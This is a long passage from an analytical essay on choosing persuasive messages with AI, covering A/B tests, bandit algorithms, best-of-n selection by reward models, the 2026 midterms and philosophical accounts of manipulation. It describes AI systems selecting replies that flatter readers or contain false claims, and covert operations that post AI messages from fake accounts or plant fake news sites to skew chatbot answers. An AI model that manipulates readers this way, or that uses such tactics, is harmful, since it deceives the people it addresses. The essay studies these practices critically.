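Companies can also use test results to train the generator. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* describes a 2024 study in which Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on A/B test results. The models then wrote email subject lines that got a higher click rate than those written by people. Meta's researchers likewise used a reward model for training rather than selection when they developed AdLlama, which writes advertising text, by reinforcement learning (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

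Training a generator for clicks can change its style far more than selecting among its drafts would. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, ordinary fine-tuning on test results raised the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. If the original model had written 12 drafts of each headline and a scorer had picked a draft containing that word whenever there was one, only about 8% of the winners would have contained it. Reaching 43.7% through selection would have required at least 82 drafts per headline.

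### Simulated audiences

GPT-4 simulated an audience for the 70 survey experiments, and simulated audiences could also rank marketing messages. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) includes an example with two versions of a marketing message. The result depends on which people the operator simulates, so an audience of mostly loyal customers could favour a different message from an audience of strangers.

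*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports growing interest in replacing the people in A/B tests with language models. That interest isn't evidence that campaigns already rank their messages this way, or that doing so would work. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, it would work if the simulated response captured everything about the message that matters for the real response. Spotify tested unadjusted predictions on Upworthy's headlines and found them both noisy and biased, and simulating more readers would reduce only the noise.

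### Testing on a small audience first

Upworthy's editors A/B tested several headlines for each article and used the winner for the remaining traffic. In one test, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A version that named Yoko Ono as the only thing standing between New York and catastrophic gas fracking got 34 clicks from 2,734 views.

Even tests of this size often give the wrong result. Headlines in Ye and colleagues' data averaged about 48 clicks each. If one headline would truly attract 20% more clicks than another, a test with that many clicks per headline would put the better one ahead only about four times in five. EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns* quotes the marketing specialist Kath Pay, who says people stop many email tests too early or run them on too few recipients. AI tools make it easier to write more versions, but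 if the audience stays the same size, each version gets fewer readers and the winner's lead becomes less reliable.

The best evidence on political advertising comes from Hewitt and colleagues. Their archive contains all 146 experiments on candidate videos that the testing company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes tests that failed, so selective publication can't have inflated the results. Four of the researchers had a financial interest in Swayable, but the company had agreed in advance that the team could publish whatever it concluded.

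The table shows the average effect on voting intention and how much the true effects of advertisements in the same experiment differed. The last column estimates how much a campaign would gain by choosing the best of four advertisements, about the number in a typical experiment. The estimate uses the formula for the gain from selection and assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment.

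| Elections | Average effect (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) | Participants per advertisement | Estimated gain over an average advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 479 | 46% |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.37 | 348 | 11% |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.33 | 717 | 16% |

In 2020, the advertisements differed less in effectiveness, so tests of a similar size would have been much worse at finding the best one. For the 2020 elections below presidential level, the data can't rule out that all advertisements in an experiment were equally effective.

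Hewitt and colleagues simulated what campaigns could gain if they spent the best amount on testing. They assumed that the standard deviation of advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, that untested advertising gained one vote per $200, and that making an advertisement cost $15,000 and testing it cost $2.50 per participant. The simulated campaigns did best by spending roughly 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing. With $1 million, they gained 1,581 more votes than they would have without testing, an increase of 32%. With $5 million, they gained 15,197 more, an increase of 61%.

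Richer campaigns gain more from testing because they can afford larger tests and show the winning advertisement to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. To calculate their vote totals, they assume that the differences between advertisements in a survey shrink in a real campaign by the same proportion as the average effect. No one had tested this assumption, and the advertisement with the largest effect minutes after viewing could also be the one whose effect fades fastest. However, in other studies the team reanalysed, advertisements that did better in one test also tended to do better when retested six months later.

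AI could change these costs. Basic television advertisements now cost hundreds of dollars to produce, according to Campaigns and Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026). At $2.50 per participant, testing one on 717 people would cost about $1,800, so the test could cost more than the advertisement. If AI-written variants resemble each other more than separately made advertisements do, campaigns will need larger tests to tell them apart. Halving the spread in true effects quadruples the number of participants needed per version for the same accuracy.

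### Changing the allocation during a campaign

A bandit algorithm starts by showing each version to some of the audience, then shows the best-performing versions to a growing share. It still sometimes shows the less-tested versions, in case their early results were bad luck.

One standard bandit algorithm shows the next reader whichever headline has the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_k + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}},$$

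where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is headline k's click rate so far, $n_k$ is the number of times readers have seen it, and t is the number of views of all the headlines. The second term is large for headlines that few people have seen, and α controls how much weight it gets.

This method begins with no information about which headline is best, so Ye and colleagues' method, LOLA, adds a language model's prediction and treats it as results from imaginary readers. For example, LOLA might count a predicted click rate of 1% as 10 clicks from 1,000 views. If the headline then gets 10 clicks from 500 real views, the combined estimate is 20 clicks from 1,500 views, or 1.3%. LOLA calculates the formula's value with and without the imaginary readers and uses the lower one, so a headline whose click rate the model overestimated soon loses its advantage.

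Ye and colleagues compared the methods by replaying Upworthy's data. With few readers, LOLA got 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test and 6–7% more than the bandit algorithm alone, while the language model's prediction did about as well as LOLA without any testing. With more readers, LOLA got 4–5% more clicks than either the A/B test or the prediction, and 2–3% more than the bandit. The bandit alone therefore got about 2% more clicks than an A/B test. These are simulations with headlines that people wrote more than a decade ago, so they don't show how much a company would gain from AI-written drafts today.

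Yahoo News and The New York Times have used bandit algorithms, according to Ye and colleagues. Newer products apply the idea to email. *How LTV.ai optimizes subject lines while the campaign is still sending* describes a system that changes subject lines during a mailing and chooses them for each recipient. *Leveraging semantic similarity for experimentation with AI-generated treatments* (Shi, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to represent texts by their meaning that can help allocate readers among AI-generated versions. If similar versions get similar responses, the results for one help predict responses to the others, which matters when there are too many versions to test separately.

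### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns used AI widely in the 2026 midterms. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a trade association survey in which 83% of political consultants said they used it regularly. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $187 million in spending on AI-generated advertisements, over 90% of it in support of Republicans. Many of those candidates lost, and analysts said the advertisements had not made a memorable difference.

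Election losses are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because the candidates might have lost by more without them. They are even weaker evidence about selection, because a campaign can use AI to make an advertisement without comparing it with alternatives. Some of the reported benefits are savings of time rather than gains in persuasion. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third in the 2024 elections, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025).

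Live testing is also thinly documented. Campaigns and Elections says campaigns can now generate dozens of versions of a television advertisement, run several at once and adjust them as results come in, but that most are just starting to do so. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says it ran tests for "the overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. That is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how many votes the tests gained.

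AI text messaging is closer to the British experiments because the AI replies to individual voters. KERA News reports in *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that campaign staff usually write the first text and an AI model takes over when someone replies. The company Vector Political said it had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year, and its partner Marty Santalucia said some people talked to its agent "for hours". The companies emphasise quick replies and learning what voters care about, and a model that writes only one draft per reply could do both.

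To train a reward model like the British one to select persuasive replies, a texting company would need both its past conversations and a measure of how each voter's opinion had changed. With the conversations alone, it could train a scorer to predict whether someone will keep texting, but people may argue at length without changing their minds.

### Covert influence operations

People running covert influence operations could use the same methods by posting several versions of a message from fake accounts, counting the shares, and repeating the most shared version. The Zurich researchers' academic study on Reddit showed that a small team can covertly post AI-written messages chosen from many drafts.

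Hindustan Times reports that the cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers to trick chatbots into giving favourable political coverage. The operators could easily test different versions without measuring voters' responses. They could ask a chatbot the same question before and after adding a page, then keep the pages that changed its answer. Publishing many sites is not evidence that they did this.

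## Why selection matters to accounts that judge manipulation by a message's history

Advertisers, campaigns and researchers have all chosen messages for their effect on readers. Whether this makes a message manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. They typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that this doesn't settle how manipulation differs from other influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion.

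Most accounts of what makes a message manipulative belong to one of three families. On content accounts, a message is manipulative because of what it contains, such as a falsehood, pressure or an appeal to a known bias; on effect accounts, because of what it does to its reader; and on causal-history accounts, because of how and why someone came to send it. To compare them, suppose the system in the bus-lane example had written 12 replies instead of four and kept a log of them all.

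| Draft (invented) | Predicted gain in support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B: gives accurate passenger numbers from a similar town | 4.6 | sent |
| D: agrees that buses are empty now and blames the delays | 3.9 | discarded |
| E: cites a study that does not exist | 3.7 | discarded |
| A: describes a nurse who relies on the early bus | 3.1 | discarded |
| F: warns that the neighbours will think the reader selfish | 2.6 | discarded |
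| C: appeals to fairness between drivers and passengers | 2.2 | discarded |
| Six others | below 2.2 | discarded |

### Content and effect

On a content account, the scores don't affect whether a message is objectionable. E is objectionable because it is false and F because it pressures the reader, but the system sent neither. B is accurate and answers the reader's point that hardly anyone takes the bus.

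The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an influential account of this kind in 1996, defining manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A true statement can do this. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants an elderly patient to stop demanding a treatment that 90% of patients survive. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% do not survive, and she decides against it.

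On Noggle's account, whether a message is manipulative depends on the message's content and on the ideals the influencer accepts, so someone who repeats a false claim in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. This makes the account hard to apply to a scoring program, which has no ideals for the people who read the messages.

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that Noggle's definition also leaves out some clear cases of manipulation. One is a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. Her voters form reasonable beliefs on good evidence. If she manipulated them, the fault must lie in why she chose those arguments.

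Tarsney (2025), in *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*, proposes an effect account for AI systems. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think). The test doesn't depend on whether an AI model has intentions. B passes if the reader would still support the bus lane after learning what it costs and how it affects other traffic. Otherwise B is manipulative, even though it is accurate and even if the system had written only one draft.

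The attitude measures in the persuasion experiments can't show which is true, because a gain of 4 points minutes after a conversation is compatible with either. To find out, researchers would have to give participants the best opposing evidence, let them think it over and ask them again. If selected replies failed this test more often than unselected ones, that would be a reason to object to selection in general under Tarsney's account, though each reply would still be judged by its own result.

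Some philosophers, including Susser and colleagues, define manipulation as hidden influence, which succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. Klenk (2021) criticises this view in *(Online) manipulation*. On this view, selection looks suspicious because a participant who sees an ordinary chat can't know that 11 other replies were rejected. But the operator could remove this concern by disclosing the selection in a notice above the chat.

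Klenk objects that whether someone manipulated you should not depend on whether you noticed. In one of his examples, a marketing expert nearing 30 sees more and more targeted advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why the advertisers are targeting her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

### How a good argument could be manipulative

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and concluded that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that this doesn't follow, because a person who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

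In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks this person manipulated you, even though everything he told you was true and you are better off for having listened.

Another of Gorin's examples closely resembles best-of-n selection, with polls serving as the scorer. A presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but she can't win if she campaigns mainly on this. She asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters, adopts the most popular policies on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so her voters act on good reasons. He still considers her manipulative because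 she chose the policies only for their popularity. In a companion chapter, *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation*, Gorin develops the idea that manipulative influence is not meant to track reasons.

However, the adviser and Green are also both concealing something. The adviser is hiding a planned lie, and Green is hiding the policy she most wants to carry out. Readers who find them manipulative may be reacting to the concealment rather than to how they chose their words. A cleaner test would be a campaigner who openly supports the bus lane, has 12 true arguments for it and uses the one that polls best. Some people probably wouldn't call her manipulative, so Gorin's examples give only limited support to the view that choosing words by their effect is enough to make a message manipulative.

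Klenk gives a more exact definition. A manipulator wants another person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of bringing this about without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Revealing reasons means helping people to recognise and act on them. This doesn't require an argument, and Klenk allows that a display of emotion can do it. Draft A's story about the nurse might therefore reveal a reason to support the lane.

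Someone can manipulate people in this sense while wanting what is best for them. A cafeteria manager may arrange the food so that schoolchildren eat more healthily, but he chooses the arrangement because it works, and it doesn't show them why healthy food is better. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he suspects it is often permissible for parents of young children. So showing that a message is manipulative on his account isn't enough to show that nobody should have sent it.

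Definitions of manipulation that refer to what someone wants are awkward to apply to software. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk therefore replaces intention with function. Influence counts as purposeful if its function is to affect people, even if no individual intended the particular effect. His main example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which optimises for a goal regardless of whether a video gives the user a reason to watch it. He cites *Manipulative machines* (2022), by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, as a related perspective.

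Recommending videos is a form of explicit selection. A recommender ranks videos that other people have made, while best-of-n ranks drafts that a generator has just written. If Klenk is right about the recommender, the same conclusion probably applies to a system that ranks replies by predicted attitude change.

### Functions that come from past selection

We need an account of where functions come from before we can say that a message has the function of changing attitudes. Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied function to a history of copying. Today's hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped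 the animals that had them survive and reproduce.

A/B testing fits this theory well. Upworthy showed later readers a winning headline because it had attracted clicks from earlier readers, so the headline's past effect explains its presence, as with the heart.

A freshly written reply has no such past. B hadn't persuaded anyone when the system chose it, so only its predicted effect can explain the choice. The reward model does indirectly link the choice to past effects. If it learned from earlier conversations that replies with more facts tended to persuade, it scores B higher for its passenger figures because similar figures worked before. The function then belongs more clearly to B's use of figures than to B as a whole.

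With an AI judge, the link is weaker still, because nobody trained the judge on measured attitude change. A message it selects could have a persuasive function only as a tool does, through the purpose of the person who set up the judge. A/B testing, rather than best-of-n selection, is therefore the clearest case of persuasive function on theories that ground functions in past effects.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use functions to explain how animals can deceive without intending to. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The females probably have no intentions about what the males believe, so a definition that requires such an intention would exclude them. But a definition that requires only a false belief would count honest mistakes as deception. Artiga and Paternotte propose that deceptive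 states have the function of causing misinformation. They also reject the usual requirement that deception must benefit the deceiver and harm the target.

This theory is more lenient towards selected messages than one might expect. The reward model selects for attitude change, not for misinformation. In the British experiments, selection made the Llama models slightly less accurate, but false claims did not appear to persuade people better than true ones. The additional errors may therefore be a by-product of selection, as the heart's sound is a by-product of pumping blood. But a false claim usually changes someone's attitude by making them believe it, so misinforming the reader is arguably part of how the claim persuades.

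Manipulation in Klenk's sense is easier to establish than deception because it doesn't require a tendency to mislead. A message is manipulative if its function is to influence the reader and revealing reasons does not explain why the system chose it.

### What an investigator can learn from the log

The reader received B and not one of the other 11 replies because the system sends the reply with the highest predicted effect on her attitude, and that was B. This explanation is complete, and all of it is in the log. It is a contrastive explanation, meaning that it explains why one thing happened instead of a specific alternative.

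It also supports an exact counterfactual. If B's score had been below 3.9 and nothing else had changed, the system would have sent D. If B had scored 4.2, the system would still have sent B. Only the ranking matters, so if every draft had scored 5 points lower, the system would still have sent B, despite predicting that B would reduce her support. The scores explain only why she received B instead of another draft, because the system would have sent a reply whatever the scores were.

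Klenk's working draft suggests a counterfactual test for manipulation. An influencer is manipulative who would still have chosen the same method if it had not revealed reasons to the other person.

For B, the result depends on how we imagine the reply failing to reveal reasons. If we delete the passenger figures, the reward model will probably give B a lower score and the system will send D instead, as though it cared about reasons. If we replace the figures with equally impressive invented ones, the score will probably stay the same, because the reward model doesn't look up passenger records, and the system will still send B.

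The second change is the better test because it removes the real reason but keeps the features that the score responds to. Klenk's distinction between means and ends supports this. He accepts that manipulators often care about reasons as a means to getting what they want, but thinks they lack the final aim of revealing them, so deleting the figures shows only that reasons were useful.

Anyone with the log and the scorer can run these tests by editing a draft and scoring it again. Klenk notes that his account lends itself to causal modelling, in which researchers work out what would have happened under different conditions. Researchers would have to guess what a human speaker would have said, but they can observe what the program does if the operator kept the same version of the scorer. If the scorer is an AI judge, they would need to repeat each test several times because its scores vary.

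An accuracy check would make the log harder to interpret. Suppose the system first discarded any draft with a false claim, then ranked the rest by predicted effect. E would have lost because it contained a false claim, and D because its predicted effect was smaller than B's. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a "decisive role" in the choice of influence, but here the answer depends on which losing draft B is compared with. His account would need to specify which comparisons count.

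### Intention and incentives

Computer scientists have developed tests that could replace a philosopher's judgement about what a system is trying to do. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of guaranteed outcomes. Leaving out a refinement for outcomes that matter only in combination, an agent that takes action $d$ intends outcome $X$ if there is an alternative action $d'$ such that

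$$\mathbb{E}[U(d') \mid X \text{ fixed as under } d] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U(d)],$$

where $U$ measures how well the agent achieves its goal. If I carry an umbrella to stay dry, and someone guarantees that I'll stay dry anyway, I may as well leave it at home. So I intended to stay dry. If someone guarantees only that my arm will get tired, I still have a reason to take the umbrella, so I didn't intend to tire my arm.

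To apply the test to the selection program, we can treat the score of the reply it sends as $U$. If we fix that score at 4.6 whichever reply the program sends, D becomes as good as B, so by this definition the program intended to send a reply with a high score. If we instead fix the reader's actual attitude after the conversation, B still scores 4.6 and D still scores 3.9. The program then has no alternative as good as B, so by the same definition it didn't intend to change her attitude.

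The result is different for the operator. If the reader were guaranteed to end up with the same attitude anyway, the operator could skip writing and scoring 12 drafts. The intention to persuade therefore belongs to the operator, who uses the program as a means. So there is no need to decide whether the program has intentions in any ordinary sense, but an investigator does need to know why the operator chose that scorer, which the log alone doesn't show.

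Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four factors on which definitions of manipulation depend: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They propose that a system is manipulative, whether or not it causes harm, if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly.

Selection is good evidence of an incentive, because the system favours replies that it predicts will change the reader. It also makes the system act as if it intended to change her, even if the intention belongs to the operator under the stricter test. It doesn't settle whether the influence is covert. If the reader saw a notice saying, "We wrote 12 replies and sent the one most likely to change your mind," the system might no longer be manipulative under Carroll and colleagues' definition. The notice would make no difference under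 Klenk's definition, because the system would still choose the reply without regard to whether it revealed reasons to her.

### Four ways to arrive at the same reply

The argument that explicit selection is the clearest example depends on comparing it with other message histories. Suppose four systems each sent reply B, word for word.

| History | What it explains about B | What it leaves unexplained |
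|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | B was among the replies the model could write to this prompt | Why it wrote B and not another likely reply, beyond chance |
| A prompt to persuade | The instruction made replies of this kind more likely | Why it wrote this persuasive reply and not another |
| Training on persuasion | Past rewards made replies with B's features more likely | Which rewards were responsible, and why it wrote this reply and not a similar one |
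| Selection among 12 drafts | B had a higher predicted effect than each of 11 recorded alternatives | Why the generator wrote these 12 drafts |

An ordinary sample may well meet half of Klenk's definition of manipulation, because nobody chose it in order to reveal reasons. The same could be said of much of what chatbots write, and Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too much generative AI as manipulative. But an ordinary sample doesn't meet the other half of the definition, which requires influence aimed at a particular result. Selection by predicted attitude change adds that aim to the specific message the reader receives.

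A prompt to persuade also supplies an aim, which the operator has written in plain language. But all 12 drafts share the same prompt, so it can't explain why the reader received B instead of D. If a system uses both a persuasive prompt and selection, we can use its log to separate the two influences, because the prompt helps explain what the drafts have in common and the scores explain which one the system sent.

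Training on persuasion is harder to trace. A reward may have changed the weights thousands of conversations before B, and its influence on B is mixed with that of everything else the model learned. Researchers can measure how much training favoured B by comparing its probability before and after training, but this doesn't identify which reply the model would otherwise have sent. To decide whether the trained model is pursuing persuasion, they might also have to work out what goals, if any, it acquired.

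When a message has been selected from several candidates, these accounts can judge it without considering the generator's goals. The generator might have written B to inform the reader, or without anything that deserves to be called a goal, but the system still sent B because of its score. The clearest evidence of this is the recorded alternatives and the fact that the criterion was applied to this particular message. Neither a prompt nor past training provides both kinds of evidence.

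The absence of any term for truth matters too, but a training reward or a prompt can omit truth just as easily, and selection doesn't have to omit it. An operator could score the same 12 drafts by how well readers understand the evidence for and against the bus lane afterwards. On Klenk's account, choosing the winner by that score would count strongly against manipulation, because its purpose would be to reveal reasons. Selection therefore matters on his view because it shows what the message was chosen for, not because choosing among drafts makes a message manipulative.

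### Where the explanation runs out

The operator can state the scorer's target in one line, such as predicted attitude after the conversation, but a reward model's actual criterion is spread across its weights. It may favour long replies, confident wording or some feature that nobody has identified. The log records B's score of 4.6 but not the reasons for it. Rescoring edited drafts can reveal some of those reasons, but there are always more edits to try.

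The score may also be wrong, and D could easily be more persuasive than B. The system chose B for its predicted persuasiveness, not its actual effect. A defender of a causal-history account can accept this, because a human manipulator who misjudges which argument will work has still chosen it for the wrong kind of reason. Klenk's definition concerns the manipulator's choice, not its success. But the difference between predicted and actual persuasiveness matters if the message's function must come from real effects. A scorer that performs no better than chance would still produce a log with 12 scores and a winner, so the log alone can't establish that the system could influence anyone.

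Selection explains which draft the system sent but not how the drafts came to exist, and this is its most important limit. Once the 12 replies are written, selection raises B's chance of being sent from 1 in 12, as it would be under random choice, to certainty. Before they are written, selection can make B at most 12 times as likely to be sent as random choice would. The rest of the explanation for the wording lies in the reader's message, the prompt, the generator's training and chance.

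Training, which has no such cap, could influence what the reader sees far more than any choice among 12 drafts. Explicit selection is the clearest case in that its influence on a particular message is the easiest to prove, but it may not be the strongest influence. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could prefer a method that leaves no rejected drafts.

An investigator also needs access to the evidence. Someone who reads one of the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments knows that it beat 15 other drafts, but can't see those drafts or the judge's instructions. Publishing a log wouldn't change the comment's causal history, but it would let outsiders examine that history.

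## Objections and hard cases: identical wording, truthful messages and selection absorbed by training

### Two readers of the same words

If a message's history can make it manipulative, two people could read the same words and only one of them be manipulated. Suppose Ann and Beth each write that hardly anyone takes the bus. Ann's system writes a single reply, which happens to be reply B with its accurate passenger numbers. Beth's system writes 12 replies and sends B because it has the highest predicted effect on her attitude. This coincidence is always possible, because any reply the system selects is one the generator could have written on a single try. A critic of causal-history accounts will say that Beth has no more reason to complain than Ann, since both read the same evidence and can check it.

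The critic is mostly right about the text, since B is equally true and equally relevant in both conversations. But the same figure can be weaker evidence when someone has picked it for its effect. Suppose each of the 12 drafts cites a different town, and the scorer rates highest the one with the largest rise in passengers. If bus lanes made no difference, and changes in passenger numbers varied between towns with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points (an invented value), the largest rise among 12 towns would still average about 29%. Ann can therefore treat her town as a fairly typical example, but Beth can't, and she has no way to tell this from the wording.

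Judging the act of sending B is different from judging B. Two rejected job applicants may receive identical letters, one because he lacked a qualification and the other because of his religion. The identical wording doesn't make the two decisions equally acceptable. Similarly, Beth's operator sent B because of its score and would have sent a reply with invented figures if one had scored higher.

The critic can point out that Ann also ran a risk, because her generator sometimes writes false claims. But only Beth's chance of receiving a false reply depended on how well the falsehood would persuade her.

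The difference is easiest to see across many messages. Suppose that 5% of a generator's replies put social pressure on the reader, and that the scorer ranks these above all others. The share of readers who receive such a reply rises from 5% with one draft per message to 46% with 12 drafts. An investigator who compared thousands of messages from the two systems would notice this without knowing how any particular message was chosen.

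A single message is much weaker evidence that the sender used selection. Selecting from 12 drafts makes any given reply at most 12 times as likely, so reading one reply can raise the odds of selection by a factor of at most 12. An investigator who initially thought selection was 1% likely could reach about 11%.

So the objection refutes the claim that selection makes the words themselves manipulative, but the sender and the practice may still deserve a different judgment. It doesn't refute Klenk's definition, because that definition concerns how someone chose a means of influence.

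### When the winning message gives good reasons

A scorer that rewards evidence might pick out good arguments even if nobody designed it to. The British experiments offer little support for this idea, since selection increased the number of factual claims in the Llama models' conversations but slightly reduced the share that were accurate. The best evidence for it comes from research on debate between AI models.

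In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In debates, two AI models with access to the story argued for different answers. In consultancy, a single model with access to the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The models wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo chose among them after being prompted to predict what the judge would find persuasive.

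| Help given to the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how strongly they optimised the arguments in tests with AI judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped consultants defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one.

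Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so the wrong side has more to gain. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) fits this explanation. It found that models persuade better when their assigned position matches what the paper calls their own beliefs.

The opponent seems to make the difference. A debater can quote a passage that the other side left out, whereas a consultant's judge has to think to ask for it. When human judges went wrong in consultancy, it was most often because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

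The rules also made real evidence more persuasive than fake evidence. A program marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked ones. Anyone who replaced a real quotation with an equally impressive invented one would lose the mark. Reply B's scorer would probably miss that kind of substitution, because nothing in the bus-lane conversation marks which passenger figures are genuine. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations and allowed only arguments, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy.

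Later work supports debate more clearly than it supports selecting for persuasiveness. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the same contrast as Khan and colleagues: AI judges became more accurate as debaters improved, but not as models trained to persuade without an opponent improved. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of drafts from one to four in a collaborative alternative to debate and found no meaningful improvement in the judge's accuracy.

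In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known technologies in which the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51% to 49%, which is not a significant change. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters did not use selection, so these results show only that an opponent helps people.

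An opponent doesn't always help an AI judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped on code and logic problems only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Most persuasive messages resemble consultancy, because the reader hears from only one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant told to argue for a particular answer. When participants did not find out whether their final answers were correct, an assistant that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always argued for correct answers.

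Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident, and flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. A reward model trained on such conversations could easily learn to select flattery.

The objection therefore succeeds for some arrangements and fails for the one in the bus-lane example. Persuasiveness can track good reasons when an opponent can answer and the judge can verify evidence. In that case, whoever set up the debate may have done so to reveal reasons, even though each side's scorer measures only approval. Courts work in a similar way. Someone who holds a causal-history account could consistently accept the debate as a whole while holding that each advocate's choice of words, taken alone, has the wrong kind of explanation. An operator who presents only one side can't use this defence.

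### Speechwriters and editors

Speechwriters draft several openings and keep the one they expect to work best, and editors do the same with headlines. If choosing words by their expected effect were manipulation, much ordinary writing would be manipulative.

Scale doesn't distinguish the speechwriter from the British system very well. A speechwriter chooses once for an audience of thousands, while the British system made about seven choices for each participant. Scale does affect how much damage a bad choice can do and how much influence one operator gains, and both are reasons to regulate automated persuasion more strictly. But the size of the audience doesn't determine whether a message is manipulative, since someone can manipulate a single person and millions can hear an honest speech without being manipulated.

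Automation matters more indirectly, because full automation removes a person's chance to notice a problem and refuse to send the message, unless the operator builds in some other check. A campaign worker who receives 12 scored drafts and sends the top one without reading any of them has no effect on which message is sent. If she reads the drafts and sends the highest-scoring one that she would defend in public, she may notice that the study in draft E doesn't exist.

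The remaining issue is concern for truth. A speechwriter who would cut her most effective line if she learned that it relied on a false figure is using effectiveness to choose among things she believes. One who would keep it is as indifferent to truth as a program that ranks drafts only by predicted attitude change. Since some speechwriters fail this standard and some programs meet it, the comparison with human writers shows that software isn't a special case, but it doesn't show that selection by effect is harmless.

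The audience's expectations also differ. People listening to a campaign speech know that someone chose the most flattering example, and they can discount it. A reader in an ordinary chat may not know that the system discarded 11 other replies, so Beth could mistake the best of 12 towns for a typical one. A notice would let her discount the example too.

A defender of human practice could add that speechwriters are bad at picking persuasive lines. Political practitioners barely beat chance when they predict which messages will persuade, so their speeches are probably less persuasive than they hope. This reduces the effect of their selection, but it isn't evidence about why they choose a line.

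### When training absorbs the selection

Developers can train a generator to write the kind of message that best-of-n would select, without a selection step, much as an editor who has spent years choosing effective headlines may begin to write them at the first attempt. They call this distillation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to generate a single reply, with each possible reply about as likely as it would be under best-of-n.

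Selection applies the earlier multiplier, $n u^{n-1}$, each time the system sends a message. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the multiplier's effect, so that it needs only one draft per message. BOND does this by penalising the model for rarely writing replies that best-of-n would often send, and for often writing replies that best-of-n would rarely send.

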